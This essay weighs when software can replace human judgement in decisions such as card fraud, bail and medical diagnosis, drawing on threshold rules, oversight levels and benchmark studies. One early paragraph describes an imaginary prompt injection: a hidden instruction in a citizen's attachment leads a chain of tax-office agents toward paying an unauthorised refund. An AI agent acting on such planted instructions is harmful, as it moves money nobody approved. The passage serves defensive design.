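# Replacing human judgement with AI in management and vital decisions, and where algorithmic error can be tolerated

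## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions that people would otherwise settle, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, who works the Saturday shift, or whether a scan shows a tumour. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the rest relies on a model, a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases to estimate something about a new one. Organisations differ in how much they let the software do. One hospital may use it to show a doctor a note, while another lets it book the examination. "The algorithm decides" can describe either case, so it helps to divide a decision into its parts before asking who should make it.

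### The parts of a decision

Suppose a bank must decide whether to block a customer's card. At two in the morning, someone uses the card to buy headphones for €95 from a foreign shop where the customer has never bought anything. The bank starts with data: the amount, the hour, the shop and the customer's past purchases. From the data it makes a prediction, say an 8% chance that a thief has the card. It also needs a valuation of outcomes, meaning how bad it is to block an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief's purchase through. The bank uses the prediction and the valuation to make a choice, then acts on it by blocking the card. A correction may follow if the customer calls and the bank lifts the block and records a false alarm.

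*A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), uses a similar list and also distinguishes three sorts of data. For the bank, training data are old payments already known to be honest or fraudulent, input data are the details of tonight's payment, and feedback data are what the bank later learns about that payment. The paper's example is a home security company. Over 97% of burglar alarms are false, and for each alarm the company must send a guard, phone the owner or do nothing. Cameras that recognise the family would improve the prediction, but the company would still have to weigh a wasted trip against an ignored burglar. Some owners would also rather put up with false alarms than have cameras in the house, so the valuation affects which prediction the company can make.

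The difference between choosing an action and carrying it out becomes easier to see when software does both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an imaginary tax office that handles complaints with three AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using tools such as a payment system. A citizen submits a scanned attachment containing an instruction, invisible to human readers, to refund 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the attachment, the next drafts a reply from the summary, and the third can make payments. The office is then about to pay a refund that no official has decided to pay. The proposed remedy begins with treating the model's text, the adoption of that text as a plan, and the payment as separate events, each with its own checks.

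### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information. The new information can be about the present as well as the future, such as whether the person using a credit card is a thief. Judgement means working out what each possible result is worth.

A decision under uncertainty combines prediction and judgement. Suppose a bank must choose an action x without knowing the true state of affairs θ, which is whether it is dealing with a thief or a customer. Prediction uses a signal s, such as a model's score, to give a probability for each θ. Judgement determines u(x, θ), the payoff when the bank does x and the truth is θ. The bank should then pick the x with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of u(x, θ) weighted by those probabilities.

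If the bank knew the payment was honest, it would hardly need judgement, since approving an honest payment is plainly better than refusing it. When the bank is uncertain, it needs to know how much better that is, and how much worse it is to approve a fraudulent payment than to refuse one. In Agrawal and colleagues' simplest model, even a perfect prediction has no value without judgement, because the decision maker knows the true state but not what the risky option would yield in that state, and so stays with the safe default.

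Software usually takes over the prediction part of a decision. When a system also acts without supervision, someone has usually made the judgement in advance and written it into the program as a rule or a set of penalties for bad outcomes. This works best for common situations, where people have had time to learn the right response. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that it also suits the rarest situations, because nobody knows a better response than a standard default, which a machine can apply. People would then handle the cases in between.

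The assumption that only humans can judge no longer always holds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sketches a research agent that chooses which datasets to analyse and picks a format for its report, asking the user to confirm only the format. These choices involve small value judgements that nobody specified as numbers. In card fraud, and in most systems that score people, a model still only makes the estimate, and someone at head office has already decided how serious each kind of error is.

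The division also shifts power. A clerk who decided on a payment herself was both predicting and judging. In *From prediction to transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) expect the right to decide to move to wherever judgement is still needed once a model predicts accurately. In the bank, that is probably the committee that sets the costs, and the clerk may have little left to decide. People may also hand over too much. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents a theoretical model in which people delegate some decisions that would have turned out better with human input.

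### Two errors and a threshold

The bank can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting when it should not, such as blocking an honest customer, and a false negative is failing to act when it should, such as letting the thief's payment through. The threshold is the predicted probability above which the system acts.

Where the threshold should lie follows from the costs of the two errors. Call them C_FP and C_FN, and let p be the probability of fraud. If the bank blocks, it makes an error only when the payment is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the payment through, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when

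(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the rule this way, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Correct decisions are assigned a cost of zero, which is harmless as long as the cost of each error means the extra cost over the correct decision.

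Suppose a mistaken block costs the bank €5 in staff time and annoyance, and a missed fraud costs it €95. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 95) = 0.05. The headphones payment has an 8% chance of being fraud, so the bank blocks the card, although the buyer is very probably the customer. Over a hundred such payments, blocking them all would produce 92 errors and cost €460, while letting them all through would produce 8 errors and cost €760. A threshold of 0.5 would minimise the number of errors, but the bank would lose more money.

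If the bank now decides that it has underrated its customers' annoyance and that a mistaken block really costs €20, the threshold rises to about 0.17 and the headphone purchase goes through, although the model has not changed. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of AI systems that buy on a consumer's behalf, makes the related argument that accurately predicting a contract's cost is useful, but the consumer's benefit depends on which contract the system then picks and on the prices sellers offer.

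A single pair of costs is also a simplification. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of card payments, where the stakes vary with the amount. Refusing an honest customer costs $20, refusing a thief is worth $20, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The probability of fraud above which a payment should be refused is then about 40% for $10, 15% for $100 and just under 4% for $1,000. It can therefore be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

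The rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Among payments with a score of 5%, about five in a hundred should turn out to be fraud. Many models miss this standard because their designers built them to classify cases correctly. Some rank cases correctly but give scores far too close to 0% or 100%. For those models, Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries different cut-offs on past cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

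A mismatch between the training data and the world does similar damage. Fraud is rare, so a bank might train its model on a sample in which half the payments are fraudulent. If the true share is one in a thousand, a score of 90% from that model corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, well under the 5% threshold. Elkan proved the formula for this correction, assuming that the share of fraud differs between the sample and the world but that fraudulent and honest payments each look the same in both. A bank that skipped the correction would block many honest customers and might wrongly conclude that the threshold was the problem.

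### How much to hand over

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. A revised version on PetroWiki, an engineering encyclopedia, has eight levels, including one where the computer acts if a human approves and one where it acts unless a human objects. Four levels of delegation are enough for most purposes.

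| Delegation level | What happens to the suspicious payment | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The program shows an analyst the score; the analyst decides and places any block | In the loop |
| Acts after approval | The program proposes a block and carries it out once the analyst agrees | In the loop |
| Acts while a person watches | The program blocks at once; the analyst follows a live list and can lift the block | On the loop |
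| Acts alone | The program blocks, and nobody follows single cases | Over the loop, or nowhere |

A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results, for instance by checking the number of false alarms each month and adjusting the threshold. Usage varies. For example, datacraft's *Human oversight*, which adapts European Union definitions, uses "human-in-command" for roughly the third role and counts work on a system's design as being on the loop. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these terms and the assumptions they carry. When a company says it keeps a human in the loop for payments, it is worth asking which ones that person can stop and whether they can do so before the money is sent.

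One decision can involve several levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and propose that designers choose how far to automate each. The bank could fully automate the analysis and still require a signature before any block.

Feng and colleagues treat an AI system's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. Designers can require a strong system to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a narrow task. They grade agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Darapaneni and colleagues propose setting the level of autonomy for each class of task. A bank might let its program block a consumer's card unaided but require a person's approval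 before it freezes a company's payroll account.

### When advice amounts to a decision

People can have less control over a decision in practice than they do on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns of this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 introduced a program that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, yet frequently followed the program's recommendation. "Frequently" is imprecise, but the reasons are fairly clear. The program has already chosen which facts matter and how to combine them before the officer sees anything, and an officer who overrides it will have to explain why if it proves right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without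 checking it enough, also makes officers more likely to follow the recommendation.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, faced the same problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to an applicant came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies as the ground for treating the score as the decision.

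That test is sensible because it is based on what lenders do rather than what the contract calls them. But an analyst who agrees with the program 99 times in 100 may have stopped looking, or may have checked every case and found the program right. The rate of agreement shows how much decisions depend on the output, but not whether anybody examined it. The EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting autonomously and design its oversight to match.

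A program that only gives advice also makes decisions when it controls which cases a person sees. Suppose the bank's analyst reviews every payment that scores above 5% and personally places each block. The bank can truthfully say that a human decides every block, but the program alone lets through the payments below 5%, because the analyst never sees them. Nearly all the missed frauds may be among those payments.

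### Judging well enough and bearing the mistakes

To decide whether an algorithm judges well enough, the bank would compare its errors, weighted by how serious they are, with those of the analysts who would otherwise check the same payments. Whether anyone can tolerate its mistakes depends on who notices them, how quickly, and whether they can put them right. A customer at home whose card is blocked can fix the problem with a ten-minute phone call. If the same program, with the same accuracy, blocks the card of a traveller who needs a room that night, the call may come too late to help.

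The threshold rule does not settle this, because it is based on averages. It treats a thousand losses of €95 the same as a single loss of €95,000, though the bank can easily absorb the small losses and a small shopkeeper might not survive the large one. A mediocre music recommender can be acceptable, while a program that doses medicines better than most doctors could still make irreversible errors. Irreversible harm is a reason for stronger checks on whoever decides, but not by itself a reason to choose a human decision maker, since a doctor's fatal mistake is just as final. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) accordingly asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

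AI systems are already used in healthcare, finance, transport, defence and public administration. They help determine who receives social benefits, which applicants an employer considers, who gets credit and what diagnosis a patient receives. Some systems only give advice, while others act on their own.

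## How algorithms and people compare in accuracy

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on two ways of combining the same facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a psychiatrist or parole officer reads the file and gives an opinion. In statistical (or mechanical) prediction, a clerk enters facts from the file into a table or equation fitted to past cases. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would pass a training course, break parole or recover from a psychosis. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more accurate. Meehl conceded that the evidence had "defects and ambiguities" (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

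### The record since 1954

Four decades of further studies produced similar results. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136 comparisons of formulas with experts in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was more accurate in 64 of them, the expert in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formula than beginners did.

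The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, and experts often did just as well. But matching experts is a good result for formulas that cost almost nothing per case and were mostly crude.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, whose weights nobody had optimised, could predict better than people. At the University of Oregon, for example, the graduate admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). An equation using test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college reached 0.38 when applied to new students. Adding up the three measures with equal weights gave 0.48. All these figures cover only students whom the committee admitted, which distorts them.

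Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining them. The Oregon formula, for example, still depended on someone knowing that grades were worth including.

### Why a plain formula does so well

A formula gives the same answer to the same file every time, while an expert's answer varies with the hour, the previous case and which detail happens to stand out. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker put the cost of this inconsistency into an equation in 1964. Leaving out a term that is usually small, an expert's accuracy r is

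r ≈ G × R_e × R_s.

Here R_e is the correlation between the true outcomes and the predictions of the best linear formula, so it measures how predictable the outcome is. R_s is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the predictions of the linear formula that best imitates them, so it measures how consistently the expert applies their own policy. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when the expert gives the facts roughly the right weights. The omitted term covers anything the expert correctly picks up that no linear formula can capture.

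A hypothetical loan officer with R_e = 0.60, G = 0.90 and R_s = 0.80 has an accuracy of about 0.43. If the bank replaces her with a formula that applies her own policy consistently, R_s rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.54. Correcting the weights as well raises G to 1 and accuracy to 0.60. In this example, most of the improvement comes from consistency.

Equal weights work for a related reason. Suppose two facts about an applicant have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the first should count twice as much as the second. A score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal score. Getting the weights somewhat wrong therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but weights estimated from a few dozen past cases can be badly wrong. That is how the simple sum beat the fitted equation in Oregon.

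Experts also often lack the feedback they need to learn from their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a psychiatrist who predicts that a patient will not become violent may never hear what happened.

### Bail in New York

Much of the early research used small samples and low-stakes ratings. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) instead examined 758,027 New York cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether an arrested defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

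The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees on defendants' age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on cases not used in training. Among the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, judges released nearly half, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, jailing the same number of people but selecting them by the model's risk ratings cut failures to appear by 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have used the ratings to jail 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

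These simulations face the selective-labels problem, because the court can observe whether defendants return only if a judge releases them. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on file. The judge releases 80 and jails 20 who seemed drunk or agitated in the courtroom. Ten percent of the 80 fail to appear, and half of the 20 would have failed to appear if released. A model trained on the released defendants would estimate everyone's risk at 10%, although the average for all 100 is 18%. It would then recommend releasing the 20 whom the judge was right to hold, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they rejected, as do employers with people they never hired.

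Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, because their outcomes were known, and had the model choose which of them to jail as well. They then compared the results with those of stricter judges on similar caseloads. The strictest fifth of judges had a jailing rate about 22 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, and about 31% fewer failures to appear. The model could have matched that reduction by raising the jailing rate only about 11 points.

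That comparison is more convincing than the headline figures of 24.7% and 41.9%, because the simulation that produced them had to assign outcomes to people who were in jail. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, then tested how much their results depended on that assumption. They also found, consistent with Tucker's equation, that a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions chose better than the judges did, so a good part of what made the judges depart from their usual policy was noise.

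A well-built model can beat judges, but not every commercial product does. COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that uses more than 130 variables, has been used in the cases of over a million US defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. However, those workers were told after each case whether they had been right, which judges normally are not. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) replicated the comparison in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and found that people did worse without this feedback. *Psychological AI* favours a middle course in which a computer selects a few good predictors, estimates their weights and rounds them. This resembles Dawes's approach and gives up precision in the hope of predicting better on new cases.

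### Doctors against language models

All the formulas in this research needed someone to describe each person as a short list of numbers. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can read a doctor's notes directly and question a patient. They therefore take over some of the gathering and coding of facts that Dawes thought people did well.

Medicine has produced the most careful comparisons. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, brings together the main ones. In three experiments with Google models, actors played patients and chatted by text with either a doctor or the AI. Tu and colleagues (2025) tested diagnosis, Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, and Liévin and colleagues (2026) tested treatment plans over several visits. Ferber and colleagues (2026) had an AI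 agent work through past emergency cases in a copy of a hospital record system. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, including one on 76 real emergency patients in Boston.

| Study | Task and cases | Doctors compared | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Correct diagnosis ranked first; 159 acted consultations | 20 in primary care | 66% | 78% |
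| Saab and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in the top three; 105 acted consultations with images | 19 in primary care | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues | Appropriate plan at the first visit; 100 acted courses of treatment | 21 in primary care | 72% | 95% |
| Ferber and colleagues | Correct diagnosis; 311 emergency records covering eight diagnoses | 10 from three specialties | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Exact or very close diagnosis at triage; 76 emergency records | 2 senior physicians | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% |

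The models did better than the doctors in every row of the table, and all of them are older than those on sale at the end of 2026. But the conditions favoured the models. Doctors rarely diagnose by typing, and in the acted consultations they could not examine patients, hear them cough or see how they walked in. In Ferber and colleagues' simulation, a program generated the patient's side of the conversation from the discharge summary, which was written after the diagnosis was known.

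The Boston experiment came closest to ordinary work. The researchers drew patients at random from one hospital's emergency department and used the text in their records as it stood at arrival, at the first examination by an emergency physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two doctors listed possible diagnoses at each stage. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and mostly answered "can't tell" when asked to guess. The model named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1%, 72.4% and 81.6% of cases at the three stages, compared with 55.3%, 61.8% and 78.9% for the better of the two doctors.

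The model led that doctor by nine patients at arrival, when information was scarcest, and by two at admission, a negligible difference, once the test results were in. The graders gave identical quality scores only 54% of the time, so small gaps deserve little weight. Brodeur and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept. An emergency physician's most pressing decisions are who needs treatment now and who can go home, and these depend on more than a correct diagnosis.

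The other experiments also had uneven results. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional references. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74%, but the confidence interval for the estimated difference ranged from just below zero to 41 points. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a physician must rule out even when they are unlikely. For a patient with chest pain, that list may matter more than the first guess. When 553 practitioners estimated the probability of disease in another set of cases, their answers varied far more than the models' did, the same inconsistency that Meehl's successors had measured.

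### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) criticised benchmarks that give a system the whole case at once. A doctor starts with a patient's complaint, then asks questions, orders tests and revises their view. The paper's benchmark, SDBench, imitates this process. The system receives a brief summary that does not give the diagnosis away. A second program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and answers each question or test order. If the case contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third program grades it from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost.

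Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next test. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that it solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the physicians' rate. A study published in Science in October 2026 made a fairer comparison, with generalist physicians who could use reference materials. The system solved 83% of cases and the physicians 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

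The Korean news report 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 journal cases and that physicians without references got 22% right. Physicians with access to textbooks and internet searches scored 14 points higher, which reduces the advertised ratio of machine to physician accuracy from nearly four to a little over two. Hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or teams rather than to a generalist working alone, but Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that the comparison included neither specialists nor teams. The same article reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel arrangement added a further gain.

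The emergency result is probably more useful, since few patients have a disease unusual enough to be written up in a journal. But both results come from simulations. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

A model can also score highly on final diagnoses while reasoning poorly on the way to them. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardised cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the alternatives. This is compatible with the Boston finding that o1 had its largest lead at triage, because the Boston researchers compared the model with doctors who had the same scanty records, whereas the 29-case study graded answers against a medical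 manual. A model can fall well short of the manual and still do better than a doctor at triage.

### Rare and severe mistakes

An accuracy rate counts a missed rash and a missed heart attack as one error each. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that weights errors by the harm they could cause. Its 100 cases are real messages in which doctors at Stanford's clinics asked a specialist for advice, rewritten to protect patients' identities. The benchmark includes 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is a harm of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher is a harm of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the extreme score.

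In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue. The weaker sample answer, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, is to go ahead with the next infusion, slowly and with protective medication. The stronger one, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is to cancel the infusion and send her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini's answer reads as careful and considerate, and a hurried doctor could easily accept it.

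The 2026 revision of the study covers 20 recent language models and 4 medical tools that search the literature before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The medical search tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the highest rate among the 31 models in the benchmark's first release was 22.2%, but the two releases cover different models, so the two highest rates do not show a trend.

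These percentages need some care. The automated grader was strict: if an answer implied a follow-up visit without stating it, the grader often recorded an omission. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as the share of real patients who would come to harm. They tested what would happen if the doctor did nothing at all, and that carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice did. And the relevant alternative to the machine is usually a busy generalist. In their trial with 101 American physicians, those working without AI scored below the leading models working alone. (Doctors with AI help did better than doctors without it, but still fell short of the models.)

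The best systems made fewer and less serious errors than a typical non-specialist on these cases, but some of their errors could do grave damage. A hospital would find the omissions hard to catch, since a plan with a missing test looks complete. The ranking also depends on a judgement about how serious each error is, much as a bank must decide how much each of its two types of error costs. Wu and colleagues count a severe error as 24 mild ones and a moderate error as 8. They chose those weights partly because nearby weights produced nearly the same ranking.

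Harm is difficult to measure. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians found unsafe answers in 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions. It also cites a test in which AI models graded answers and showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, with a coefficient of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement. The grader in the NOHARM study agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, probably because it only had to match each answer against a list that specialists had already rated. Scores are much less reliable when a model has to grade an answer's general safety without such a list.

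Tidy cases also leave out the risk of bad information from a colleague. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models after adding a clinician's mistaken reasoning to the case. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 59.3% of the suggestions that could cause mild harm and 25.9% of those that could be fatal. For 14 of the models, the rate fell steadily as the danger rose. Running a model several times and keeping only the recommendations that recurred cut the repetition of potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3% across the models.

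### Broken legs, missing aims and changed conditions

Meehl supplied the best-known objection to his own findings. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. You would be foolish to follow the formula, and no one could have built it to include every such accident.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", an exception that justifies overriding the formula. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the evidence included an interview, even though the interview should have given them extra information. The bail data are stronger evidence. Judges released half of the riskiest defendants. If they had good private reasons for doing so, those defendants should have turned out safer than their files suggested, but more than half of them failed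 to appear. Selective labels cannot explain this result, because the defendants were released and their outcomes were observed.

The objection is stronger in medicine. A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and sweating has learned something important, but the experiments in the table withheld that information from both the doctors and the AI, so they don't measure how much a doctor gains from being in the room. Brodeur and colleagues make the same point about sounds and images. The best reply is that staff can write down what they see. A formula in 1954 could use "grey and sweating" only if someone had planned for it, but a language model can read the phrase in a note. The model would still lack anything staff notice but can't describe or don't have time to type.

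A score may also predict the wrong thing. A judge may care about violence, a defendant's job or who looks after the children, while the model predicts only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues could check the effect on crime, but their data did not cover jobs or children. When the model chose whom to jail, rearrests fell in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and the model could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

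A case from healthcare clearly shows the harm an algorithm can do when it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated the Black patients as healthier. It predicted costs accurately but was poor at choosing who needed extra care. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The strongest argument for writing an aim down is that people can then inspect and correct it much more easily than an unstated aim in a doctor's head, though this helps only if somebody checks whether the aim is right.

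A formula fitted to last year's defendants or one hospital's patients may fail on others. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that systems that have mastered multiple-choice exams may still do poorly when they must revise an opinion because new evidence conflicts with the old. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cautions that algorithms do not necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings. In its forecasting experiment, people and the model were about equally accurate, and the people who could tell when the model would help also tended to be the better forecasters.

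People's experience also goes out of date, and they may take longer to notice. An organisation can check a model's predictions against actual outcomes each month and refit it when it becomes less accurate. This requires outcomes from the whole range of cases, including those the organisation would normally reject. A bank can let through a small random sample of suspicious €95 payments to find out which were fraudulent, but a hospital cannot withhold treatment from a random sample of patients with suspected sepsis to test its model.

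## What makes an error recoverable

An error is recoverable if somebody can notice and undo it, or fully make good the damage, before it does lasting harm. Whether this is possible depends on the decision, the person affected and how the organisation around it works. An error rate doesn't measure recoverability because it counts mistakes, not what happens after them.

### Five conditions

An error can be corrected only if someone notices it. A customer whose card fails at the till knows something is wrong and has good reason to ring the bank. False negatives, such as a blood test that a doctor's software left out, are less likely to be noticed. Some false positives also stay hidden, since a rejected job applicant can rarely tell whether a faulty score or strong competition was to blame. Noticing an error also achieves little unless the person can stop it or reach someone who can.

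An error must also be noticed and repaired within the correction window, the time between a wrong decision and the point at which its harm can no longer be undone. Two days is soon enough to answer a complaint about a parking fine, but too late for someone who needs a medicine tonight. In many cases, the harm becomes permanent gradually. A family whose benefit stops by mistake may borrow in the first week, miss the rent in the fourth and lose the flat by spring. The agency can pay the arrears at any point, but a later payment undoes less of the harm.

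The organisation must then be able to reverse the act or compensate for it. Reversal restores the earlier state, as when a bank lifts a block. Compensation leaves the loss in place and pays for it, which works well for a wasted taxi fare but badly for a month in jail.

The victim needs the means to complain. She has to know there was a decision, get reasons specific enough to dispute, find the evidence, and reach a person with authority to change the result. She also has to get by until the answer comes, which is harder if the organisation takes her money in the meantime. People who are ill, poor or bad at paperwork complain less, and errors often hurt them most. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works.

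Lastly, the errors should not be correlated, meaning that a system should not make the same mistake in many cases at once. If a hundred thousand cards are wrongly blocked in one morning, a call centre that can unblock a hundred a day cannot correct the errors in time. Correlated errors can therefore be unrecoverable even when each case, taken alone, meets the other conditions.

### The cost of errors, caught and uncaught

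Suppose a system makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. Someone catches a share d of the errors in time, and each of those costs r to repair. Each of the others does unrepaired harm h. The expected loss is

L = N × e × [d × r + (1 − d) × h].

Take two imaginary programs that each make a million decisions, and let one unit of loss be the cost of a short phone call.

| | Program that blocks cards | Program that doses a drug |
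|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 1% | 0.01% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share caught in time d | 99% | 20% |
| Repairs, at r = 1 | 9,900 | 20 |
| Unrepaired harm | 100 errors × 10 = 1,000 | 80 errors × 10,000 = 800,000 |
| Loss L | 10,900 | 800,020 |

The dosing program makes a hundredth as many errors but causes about 73 times the loss. To bring that loss down to 10,900, the hospital could either cut the error rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 734,000, or leave the program as it is and raise the share of errors caught in time from 20% to about 98.9%. Both are difficult, and a hospital that looks only at accuracy will overlook the second option.

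Choosing a value for h is a judgement, like setting the costs in the threshold rule. False positives and false negatives usually differ in all four quantities, so it is better to compute a loss for each and add the two. The formula also holds d, r and h fixed, but in practice delay raises the cost of repair, and a large number of errors lowers the share that anyone catches.

### Keeping options open

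Two economics papers from 1974 explain why irreversibility should be weighed separately. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Development destroys the land for good, while waiting keeps both options open until more is known about the land's value. They showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of that later choice against developing. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry similarly found that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

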